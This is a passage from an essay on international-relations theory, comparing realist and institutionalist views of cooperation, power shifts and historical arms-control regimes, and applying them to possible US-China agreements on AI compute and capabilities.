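Mearsheimer disagreed most concretely with Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin about the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain wanted its European partners to keep up sanctions against Argentina. Martin had found that the European Community helped by linking the sanctions to British concessions on its budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer replied that no government had to risk anything vital and that Britain could have made the same bargains without the Community. Keohane and Martin answered that Community members had acted sooner than states outside it. Japan at first refused to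 impose sanctions, and the United States did so only after fighting had broken out. The comparison suggests that membership made a difference, though a dispute among friendly governments is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

Realists expect a state to keep its allies from becoming competitors. Ruggie (1995), in *The False Premise of Realism*, pointed out that the United States instead encouraged Western European countries to unite after 1945, and that President Eisenhower backed a plan for a joint European army. Ruggie conceded that Washington would not have done this without a Soviet threat, so Grieco could explain the support by a low k between allies. But Grieco could not so easily explain why Washington preferred permanent institutions to the limited, temporary commitments that realists such as George Kennan recommended.

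### Realists who expect cooperation

Mearsheimer is an offensive realist because he thinks states try to maximise their relative power. Defensive realists think states mainly want to keep the position they have. Grieco is one of them, although his formula rewards a state for getting ahead as much as it penalises the state for falling behind. The extra value of cheating, 5k, comes entirely from that reward. Without it, the weight on the future needed for the even deal stays at 0.5, however much a state fears falling behind.

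Fear of falling behind still makes cooperation harder when a state isn't sure whether its partner will cheat. Suppose that B will either cheat from the start or keep the deal for as long as A does, and that A puts a weight of 0.9 on the next round. If A has no fear of falling behind (k = 0), it should try the deal if it sees at least a 6% chance that B is honest. That threshold rises to 27% when k is 1 and 41% when k is 2, because being cheated hurts A more.

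In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that this fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind distrust between states that would both prefer peace. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Bars on a homeowner's windows don't threaten the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also threaten any country with a coast. Other governments could not rely on British goodwill, partly because no government can bind its successors.

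Jervis expected the security dilemma to be more severe for some states than others. States that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what the other side does, while vulnerable ones have to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, which had powerful neighbours, claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. Cooperation has the best chance when a state could bear being cheated but would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed.

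He thought two features of weapons mattered most: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether arming for defence looks different from preparing an attack. States can protect themselves without frightening anyone if defence is easy and visibly defensive. But even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly or strike first when attack is easy and both kinds of preparation look alike.

Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, concluded that cooperation can be a form of self-help. A state that limits its weapons in return for limits on its rival's may be safer than it would be after an arms race. Miller credits him with trying to find a realist route to cooperation, but faults him for not saying what it would look like as an institution.

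Recent models complicate the idea that strong defences bring calm. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) pointed out that arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war, so governments have a reason to build them even if they do not fear invasion. Trager (2024) extended that model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and found that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under some conditions. Knowing which side a technology favours may therefore not be enough to predict how states will behave.

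### Which conditions AI meets

AI meets Snidal's condition for strong relative-gains concerns fairly well, because the leading developers are in two rival states. Other countries can buy, copy or adapt models, but none is capable enough to replace the United States or China in a deal between them. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled race between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), for which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House brought together experts, the editors expected the race to intensify.

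The unequal division of compute makes a fair deal hard to define. Epoch AI puts the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which can be treated as 72 and 10 units. If a treaty let each side add 10 units, the American stock would grow by 14% and China's would double. The American lead would stay at 62 units, but the ratio would fall from about seven to one to about four to one. If each side could instead grow by 50%, the ratio would stay the same and the lead would widen to 93 units. Each government could call one of these terms equal and the other a loss. An institution could count the chips, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether to measure the lead as a ratio or a difference.

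Military value raises k for the reason Powell gave, and AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate. According to Grieco, institutionalists expect more cooperation when a deal brings benefits in several areas at once, because the total gain is larger, while realists expect less, because a rival could turn an industrial gain, such as better factories from a shared AI model, into a military one.

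The balance between attack and defence in AI is uncertain. With models that find software flaws, for example, the advantage may depend on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. Jervis's second condition, whether states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, gives a clearer and worse outlook. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a model for defence or for attack, and a government can switch from one to the other without building anything.

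Jervis added that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel. American officials who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how much a temporary lead mattered, which is also uncertain for AI.

Offensive and defensive realists would give AI powers different advice, and would expect different conduct from them.

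| | Offensive realists | Defensive realists |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Only with allies who help against the rival | Also with the rival, if it makes the rival safer without making it more dangerous |
| Deny | However large the lead already is | Up to the point where denial frightens the rival more than it weakens it |
| Accept limits | Only if they preserve or widen the lead | If the state could survive being cheated and the rival accepts limits too |
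| Race | As long as the rival could catch up | Mainly when attack seems easy or the rival seems hostile |

Defensive and offensive realists disagree most about a very large lead. Jervis thought that a state could become so strong that it no longer feared being cheated, and that its rivals would then have no leverage over it and would arm themselves. A defensive realist in Washington could therefore want a lead big enough to withstand Chinese cheating but worry about making it bigger. An offensive realist would see no reason to stop short of hegemony. Qian's finding that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough fits offensive realism, though it may only show that officials haven't settled on a goal.

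China has the same reasons to care about relative gains, so a simple freeze is unattractive to it. A cap on new AI supercomputers would preserve the existing gap, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. Realists of both kinds would expect China to refuse or to demand an exemption until it had caught up, and would expect Washington to reject the exemption.

Realists have less reason to expect a deal to fail when both sides would gain almost equally. Grieco's formula multiplies k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, by the difference between the two sides' gains, so even bitter rivals can agree when that difference is close to zero. A common format for reporting AI accidents, for example, would give neither side much that it could turn into power.

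## Do institutions survive a power shift?

A deal that divides gains evenly when states sign it may not do so later. Economies grow at different speeds, new weapons appear, and a government that accepted modest terms when it was weak may become strong enough to insist on better ones. Scholars disagree about what happens to the rules then.

### Rival answers

Hegemonic stability theory, which the economist Charles Kindleberger developed in the 1970s, holds that an open world economy needs a single dominant state, or hegemon. It treats openness as a public good, a benefit that is available to everyone and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Suppose that policing a sea route costs 10 a year and is worth 30 in total to the states that trade along it. A state with half the trade gains 15, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody helps. If its share falls below a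 third, it gains less than 10 and stops policing the route.

Other states could still step in. Two states with a third of the trade each would gain 10 apiece and could split the cost. Snidal and others concluded that a small group can do a hegemon's work, but each member has to trust the others to pay.

Robert Gilpin was more pessimistic in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that dominant states write rules that suit them, and that these rules still favour them after growth has shifted power to other states. The rising states then demand changes, and the declining state resists. Gilpin thought that great wars had usually settled these disputes, after which the winners wrote new rules.

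Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* largely against this view. American economic dominance had shrunk by the 1970s, yet governments kept up much of the cooperation the United States had sponsored. He argued that existing rules are easier to keep than new ones are to build, so rules can stay in place well after power has shifted. Suppose an institution is worth 10 to a government, a better one would be worth 12, and negotiating the replacement would subtract 5. The government will keep the old institution until the new one would be worth more than 15.

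John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) describes a state that has just won a major war and knows its dominance won't last. It accepts limits on its power, and in return weaker states agree to an order that will still protect its interests after it declines. They agree because they fear the winner will otherwise dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thought democracies were best at such bargains because outsiders can see how they make decisions. He also thought institutions become harder to leave over time, like the VHS video format, which became harder to abandon as more people bought it.

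Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, a University of Chicago dissertation, objected to the comparison because households drifted into using VHS, whereas great powers bargain over rules deliberately and watch who benefits. Ikenberry also cited what states have already spent on an institution, and Choi replied that rational governments ignore sunk costs. That is right about past spending, but the 5 in the example above is a future cost, so a rational government would count it. Choi relies on the same cost to explain why great powers don't rewrite their rules after every small change in power. Ikenberry expected institutions to hold only if the change was not too large, so the two agree about small power shifts and disagree about how large a shift an institution can survive.

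In *Bound to Fail*, Mearsheimer (2019) argued that the US-led liberal order after the Cold War was "possible only in unipolarity", when there is a single great power. He thought the order had undermined itself. Its attempts to spread democracy, open borders and powerful international bodies provoked nationalist opposition. Free movement of goods and money hurt poorer and middle-class voters in the democracies. The order also helped China grow, which ended the unipolarity it depended on. Mearsheimer expected it to be replaced by a thin set of worldwide rules alongside two rival orders, led by the United States and China.

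Ikenberry thinks openness gives rising states a reason to keep the order, while Mearsheimer thinks openness produced the rival that would end the order. They could both be right, since China may want to keep the rules that made it rich and change the ones that restrict it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "liberal order" covers so much, and Glaser argued that the concept itself was misguided (Belfer Center, *International Security Journal Highlights*). The United Nations and GATT lasted through four decades of Cold War, so some institutions that unipolarity strengthened may outlast it.

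### The commitment problem

Keohane and Ikenberry explain why a rising state might go on accepting old rules. A declining state also has a choice, because it can act while it is still strong. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Fearon described the problem in 1995, and Powell later showed that it lies behind several explanations of war.

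Suppose states A and B both want a prize, such as a stretch of coast, that yields 1 a year for 11 years. If they fight, the winner takes it for all the remaining years, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but B is growing, and from next year A would win with probability 0.3.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1, or 6.5, to A and 4.3 to B. The war wastes 0.2, so both would prefer a peace in which A got 6.6 and B got 4.4.

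B can promise this, but it can't make A believe it. B can hand over at most this year's whole yield, which is 1. The rest of A's share has to come later, when B is stronger. From next year, B could get 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves A at most 3.1 of the remaining 10. The best peace that B can credibly offer is therefore worth 1 + 3.1 = 4.1 to A, and A attacks.

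Better information would not prevent the war, because A already knows what B has and what B wants. To prevent it, an institution would have to close a gap of 2.4. Any one of these changes would be enough.

| Change | How large it has to be |
|---|---|
| B pays a penalty if it breaks its promise | At least 2.4, or 24 times what a war costs it |
| The shift is smaller | A's chance of winning falls to 0.54 instead of 0.3 |
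| The shift is slower | A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over six years, by 0.05 a year |
| War is more destructive | It costs each side 1.3 instead of 0.1 |

A hegemon could impose the penalty if A and B were small, but nobody can if they are the two strongest states in the world. The penalty then has to come from what B would lose elsewhere, such as markets and allies. Ikenberry hopes institutions provide roughly this kind of penalty. An agreement could also shrink or slow the power shift by limiting whatever drives it, although B would want compensation for growing less. War became more destructive mainly because of nuclear weapons, which did not come from institutions.

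The slower shift lets B compensate A a little each year. A ends up just as weak as it does in the faster shift, but it never loses more in one year than B can make up for.

The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that A is certain it will decline and that the winner of the war gets everything. Real governments often let rivals overtake them. Britain accommodated the United States around 1900, and Washington did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, though some Americans urged it to. But the same reasoning applies to steps short of war. A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to impose an embargo while it still has something to withhold.

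### Which security institutions lasted

Choi argues that security institutions are most likely to remain effective after a large shift in power if they have one great power and rules that mainly bind minor powers. If there are several great powers, they have to bargain over new rules after a shift, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength. If the rules restrict great powers, one that has gained strength will demand looser rules and can ignore the old ones if it doesn't get them.

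In this account, institutions are mainly useful for showing weaker states what strong states will tolerate. Without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a government seeking a bomb could dispute whether refusing inspectors broke any rule. Keohane thought clear information helped states generally, whereas Choi thinks it mostly benefits the great powers.

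Three case studies support the argument:

- The Concert of Europe was an understanding among the great powers after the defeat of Napoleon in 1815. Its rules covered them as well as smaller states. It coped with France's return to the top rank, but not with Britain's industrial rise and the growing split between Russia and the Western powers, and it broke down in the Crimean War of the 1850s.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty outlived the Soviet Union. Russia might have helped North Korea's nuclear programme to get back at Washington, but it cut military and economic aid to its old ally. China also kept its distance for much of the 1990s, though it wanted milder pressure than the United States did.
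- NATO lost its main enemy and carried on. Its one great power, the United States, provides most of the nuclear protection, while allies such as Germany are expected to go without nuclear weapons of their own.

These cases fit the theory well, but Choi chose them partly because they showed extreme values of both the causes and the outcome. That makes the contrast between them clearer but doesn't show how common the pattern is. The cases also differ in other ways. For example, the Concert's members had no nuclear weapons to deter them from fighting one another.

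The definition of effectiveness is also modest. Members must not go to war with one another, the great powers must make a sustained effort to cooperate, and the rules must have helped with at least one major problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore qualifies even though North Korea left it and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The ban on war also makes the theory partly true by definition, since Choi assumes that no minor power would dare to fight its institution's only great power. That assumption leaves out wars between minor members, such as the one Greece and Turkey, both in NATO, nearly fought over Cyprus in 1974.

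Choi also lists 18 major security institutions since the nineteenth century and rates each one, which allows a broader test.

| Rating in 2021 | Rules mainly bind minor powers | Rules bind great powers too |
|---|---|---|
| More or most effective | 3 | 1 |
| Moderately effective | 0 | 2 |
| Less or least effective | 0 | 5 |
| Defunct | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

Institutions that left great powers free received three of the four best ratings, as the theory predicts. But three of the six were defunct: the Warsaw Pact and two Western-backed alliances, SEATO in South-East Asia and CENTO in the Middle East. Each had only one great power. The other column looks only slightly worse on survival. The Concert and the League of Nations, both listed there as "least effective", are also gone, and the last of the START treaties on nuclear arms expired in February 2026. In total, seven of the twelve institutions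 are defunct.

Choi put the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states, in the top category, but that rating also looks doubtful now. The alliance's members Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan fought on their border in 2021 and 2022, and Armenia froze its participation in 2024.

A single great power therefore seems to make an institution easier to run without making it last. The institution lasts if the great power stays strong and still wants it, which is close to what Gilpin would expect. NATO met both conditions. Choi shows that Washington wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and promote democracy, while European governments feared Russia, worried about a reunited Germany and had weak armed forces. Larger statistical studies by Brett Ashley Leeds and others, which Choi cites, found that alliances were more likely to end after changes in power,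 though less so among democracies. These findings give some support to both Gilpin and Ikenberry.

### The post-1945 order and the WTO's appeals body

Gilpin and Choi expect a rising state to attack the old rules and a declining one to defend them. But in 2025 and 2026 the United States, which had done most to write the rules, criticised them more openly than China did. At his Senate confirmation hearing for secretary of state in January 2025, Marco Rubio called the post-war order "not just obsolete" but a weapon that others were using against America. A year later President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that the world was in "a rupture, not a transition".

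China presents itself as the defender of a UN-centred system, and in September 2025 Xi Jinping launched a Global Governance Initiative on that theme. This supports Ikenberry's view that a rising state can find an existing order worth keeping. But defending rules in speeches is easy, and when an international tribunal rejected China's main claims in the South China Sea in 2016, China refused to accept the ruling.

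Mearsheimer attributes the strain on institutions to the return of great-power competition. Keohane and Joseph Nye put more weight on American choices. In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), they argue that Trump was weakening the United States by attacking the alliances and economic ties that gave it influence. Their argument implies that a hegemon can damage its own order before any rival is strong enough to do so.

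The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over from GATT in 1995, offers a closer test because it had a court that could rule against a great power, which is rare in world politics. A government that lost a case under GATT could block the ruling, but a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. The loser can first appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body, where three members hear each case. But WTO members fill vacancies on that body by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment.

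For some years the WTO's dispute system appeared to constrain Washington. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel for three years. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted them the next month. He said they had done their job, but they still had more than a year to run, so the ruling and the threat of retaliation probably influenced his decision.

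American officials increasingly complained that the World Trade Organization's appeals judges were inventing obligations and making it too hard to act against cheap or subsidised imports, many of them Chinese. The Obama administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016. The first Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. Because presidents of both parties took part, one leader's dislike of international bodies can't fully explain the policy.

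The change is clear from steel tariffs, which the United States imposed again in 2018 under Trump, this time on grounds of national security. WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, and Washington appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges. Panel rulings are suspended while an appeal is pending, so these never took effect. In 2025 Trump raised the tariff to 50%.

The rest of the system has lasted better. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up their own appeals process. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the European Union against China in a patent dispute, so at least one great power still accepts a process in which it can lose. The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72% of world goods trade still took place on its standard terms, down from around 80%. But India and Indonesia have also filed appeals that nobody can hear, copying the American tactic.

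Keohane was right that members would repair an institution instead of abandoning it when the leader withdrew its support, but the repair doesn't bind the leader. Washington disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by withholding its consent to new judges, without having to leave the WTO or persuade other members to change the rules.

Institutions of this kind should work more easily in trade than in security. Choi notes that being cheated over arms can threaten a state's survival, and expects great powers to give security bodies less freedom than they give others. Ranjit Lall, whose work Choi discusses, found that some international organisations protected themselves from governments by doing technically complex work and finding influential allies outside government. A technical AI body might do the same for a while, but it would lose much of that protection if governments came to see its work as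 a matter of national security.

### Power shifts and AI rules

The record suggests that rules to keep AI capabilities from minor powers should last longer than rules the leading powers use to limit each other. If the United States and China agreed to keep models that could help design biological weapons away from smaller states and private groups, both would still gain from the rule after one had pulled ahead. A cap on both countries' training runs would become less attractive to whichever side expected to win without it.

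| AI rule | Whom it mainly binds | Likely result of a power shift |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China keep dangerous capabilities from others | Minor powers and private groups | The rule survives, with disputes over enforcement |
| One great power sets terms for access to its chips and models | Its partners | The rule survives while the leader is strong and interested |
| The United States and China cap each other's AI | Both great powers | The side that gains strength demands new terms or breaks the cap |

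The second row resembles the rival orders that *Bound to Fail* predicts. An American-led group of countries that share compute could last a long time, but it would not restrain either great power.

The rules in the first row would be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. The stated purpose of a ban on publishing dangerous weights would be to keep capabilities from others, but the ban would restrict China's industry more than America's, because the strongest American models are closed and many Chinese ones are not. It would therefore be partly a rule between the great powers and would face the same pressures as a mutual cap. Washington and Beijing also compete to supply other countries with AI, so a government that one refuses can turn to the other.

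Smaller states might accept such rules even if they disliked them. Choi uses Lloyd Gruber's idea of "go-it-alone power", in which great powers set up an institution without asking other states, which then join because staying out would be worse. A formal treaty also lets a weak government tell its voters that it is following international law, which is easier to defend than obeying a great power. But a few smaller economies have leverage. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so neither great power could easily run a system of denial without them.

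Whether a mutual cap would survive depends mainly on how suddenly AI could shift power. Choi found that serious demands to rewrite institutions usually came after decades of uneven growth, but allowed that technology could change the timing. If the rapid growth of AI supercomputers changes military strength steadily, the side losing ground can be compensated year by year, as in the slower shift in the table above. If one system could give its owner a decisive advantage within months, there would be no time for compensation, and the side that expected to lose would have the most reason to act first.

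Uncertainty about who will gain could help. The United States is ahead in compute and China may be ahead in industrial use, so neither can be sure whether it is A or B in Powell's problem. A treaty signed while that is unclear has a better chance than one signed after a clear winner emerges. The treaty would probably also need limits that adjust as the balance changes, so that the side gaining ground can seek new terms without breaking it, and enough independence that neither side could disable it by refusing to appoint its staff.

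## What do earlier limits on weapons and technology show?

Great powers have long tried both to limit one another's weapons and to keep weapons or technology from other states. This section compares six such attempts by whom the rule bound, whether anyone could check compliance, whether the rule changed what states did, and why it lasted or ended. The cases are famous ones, not a random sample, so they can show how rules work and fail but not how often.

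| Rule | In force | Whom it bound | How members checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Five naval powers | By watching shipyards, without inspectors |
| Baruch Plan | Never | Every state, if adopted | An international body would have run the dangerous work itself |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | International inspectors |
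| SALT I to New START | 1972–2026, with gaps | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Satellites, and later inspectors too |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | All members equally | No inspectors |
| CoCom, then the Wassenaar Arrangement | 1950–1994, then since 1996 | Exporting states, to deny others | Members reviewed one another's sales, and later only shared information |

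### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including many still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

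Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. American planners assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its strength for every thousand miles it sailed from base. After crossing 3,000 miles of the Pacific, an American fleet of 5 would fight like one of 3.5, which would beat a Japanese fleet of 3 but only match one of 3.5. Japan accepted 60% partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio they would accept.

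Nobody inspected the fleets, but battleships were hard to build in secret because they took years to finish and foreign naval officers could watch the yards. A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per ship and declared that they complied with it.

Many of the ships limited by the Washington Naval Treaty were already under construction, so the case gives a better idea than most of what states would have built without the rule. The United States stopped work on 13 capital ships and turned two of them into aircraft carriers. Institutionalists explain better than realists why all three navies stopped together. Realists can argue that the treaty only recorded what the American and Japanese governments could afford, since Congress was already reluctant to pay for the fleet and the navy was using nearly a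 third of Japan's budget. But neither government could safely save the money unless the other did too, and the treaty made that possible.

Realists explain the rest better. The navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit, until the London treaty of 1930 covered them. Japan wanted to dominate East Asia and came to see the ratio as an obstacle. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The old limit for a battleship had been 35,000 tons, and Japan then began building the *Yamato*, at more than 60,000. The treaty had delayed competition in battleships by more than a decade but hadn't removed Japan's reason to compete.

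### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which doubted that inspection alone could work. The same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

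Under the American plan, the United States would give up its roughly nine bombs only once the system was working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls later. The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme while its rival still had the bomb, while the Soviet timetable would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check the Soviet Union. At the end of 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

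Scholars disagree about how much difference better diplomacy could have made. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy and American domestic politics as well as the growing Cold War and worries about sovereignty. Institutionalists could therefore argue that a less secretive process might have produced a deal. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

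Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy, which favours the realist view. Even a plan with better-ordered steps would have required him to stop while he was behind. Offensive realists have more difficulty explaining why Washington considered giving up its monopoly at all, although its terms would have left the United States with the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

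### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons while promising to pursue disarmament. Other members promise never to acquire such weapons and may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026).

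The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only at selected facilities, under voluntary offer agreements (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*).

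In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). In 2026, nine states had them. Kennedy's figure is a poor guide to what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't show that the treaty prevented the other six to 16. *Nuclear Futures* (Yusuf 2016) found that few subjects in international security had been studied as closely and forecast as badly as nuclear proliferation.

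Some states also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, said that Sweden and Switzerland gave up early because of the cost and that Argentina and Brazil did so after the Cold War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. West Germany and Japan had American protection.

On a realist reading, the two superpowers didn't want more nuclear rivals and pressed weaker states to accept a rule that barely constrained the superpowers themselves. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Most of the states that stayed may not have wanted the bomb enough to make the sacrifices it required. This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified in studies of compliance.

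Institutionalists can argue that nuclear inspections have constrained states. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the agency's samples. The alarm led to a 1994 deal with Washington that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Without the inspections, North Korea would probably have had more plutonium by 2002. Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, but governments responded by agreeing in 1997 on wider inspection powers in states that accept them. Governments would not have needed better inspections if the treaty merely recorded the distribution of power.

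The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on weaker states, but an effect on the nuclear powers is much harder to find. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026 and found that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals.

The treaty's last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to criticism of its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned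 American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The treaty remains in force anyway, and Choi would expect it to last because its rules mainly bind minor powers.

### Missiles and warheads

In 1972, Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit their own weapons. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down missiles, later reduced to one. The limit on defences protected each side's ability to strike back. If one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating, and might fear an attack.

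SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile. By the late 1980s each had more than 10,000 strategic (long-range) warheads. Later treaties limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under START I (1991), 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty (2002) and 1,550 under New START (2010).

The decline is less steep than it looks because the counting rules changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. The second limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly arm.

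New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, though the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. If a state secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random each year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and an 88% chance over two years. So inspectors could deter large-scale cheating without looking at every missile.

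Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data. Washington then withheld its own data.

Russia said it would keep to New START's main limits, but the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) accused it of breaking the treaty's rules on inspections, notifications and data. American officials, relying on satellites and other national intelligence, found no large-scale activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead ceiling for part of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

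Institutionalists can make a good case from those three years. Russia still roughly kept the limits, even though inspections had ended and the two governments were on opposite sides of a war. Both had also planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Earlier, the ABM Treaty had restricted American missile defence research. In 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading of the treaty, although the Reagan administration wanted a looser reading. Two years later Moscow admitted that a radar in Siberia violated the treaty and agreed to take it down.

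But Russia had other reasons for restraint. An expansion would have cost money, and the United States could have responded quickly by loading up to 800 stored weapons onto its bombers. SIPRI's estimates, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, show Russia's deployed warheads rising from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, while the American figure stayed at about 1,770. These totals can exceed the 1,550 limit without a violation because SIPRI includes weapons stored at bomber bases. Russia's 13% increase shows that the limits left it some room to grow.

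Realists have a better explanation for when the limits ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to retaliate effectively. Moscow had once said that this would justify leaving START I, but it stayed in that treaty and signed the Moscow Treaty. China's growing arsenal then became an obstacle to New START. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and says its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quoted Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, who called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

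New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep its limits for another year, and Trump had said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. According to NTI, a research group that works to reduce nuclear threats, Trump told *The New York Times* in January that "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. A few days after the expiry, Russia said it would still observe the limits if the United States did (Wolf, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

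Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

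China has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. If it reached 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, so a freeze on all three stockpiles would keep it far behind. Trump said that Beijing had asked him to cut 2,000 American warheads in return for stopping its own build-up, which he found hard to accept. In one statement, Xi didn't repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it negotiates. That may signal some flexibility, but it doesn't mean China has dropped the demand.

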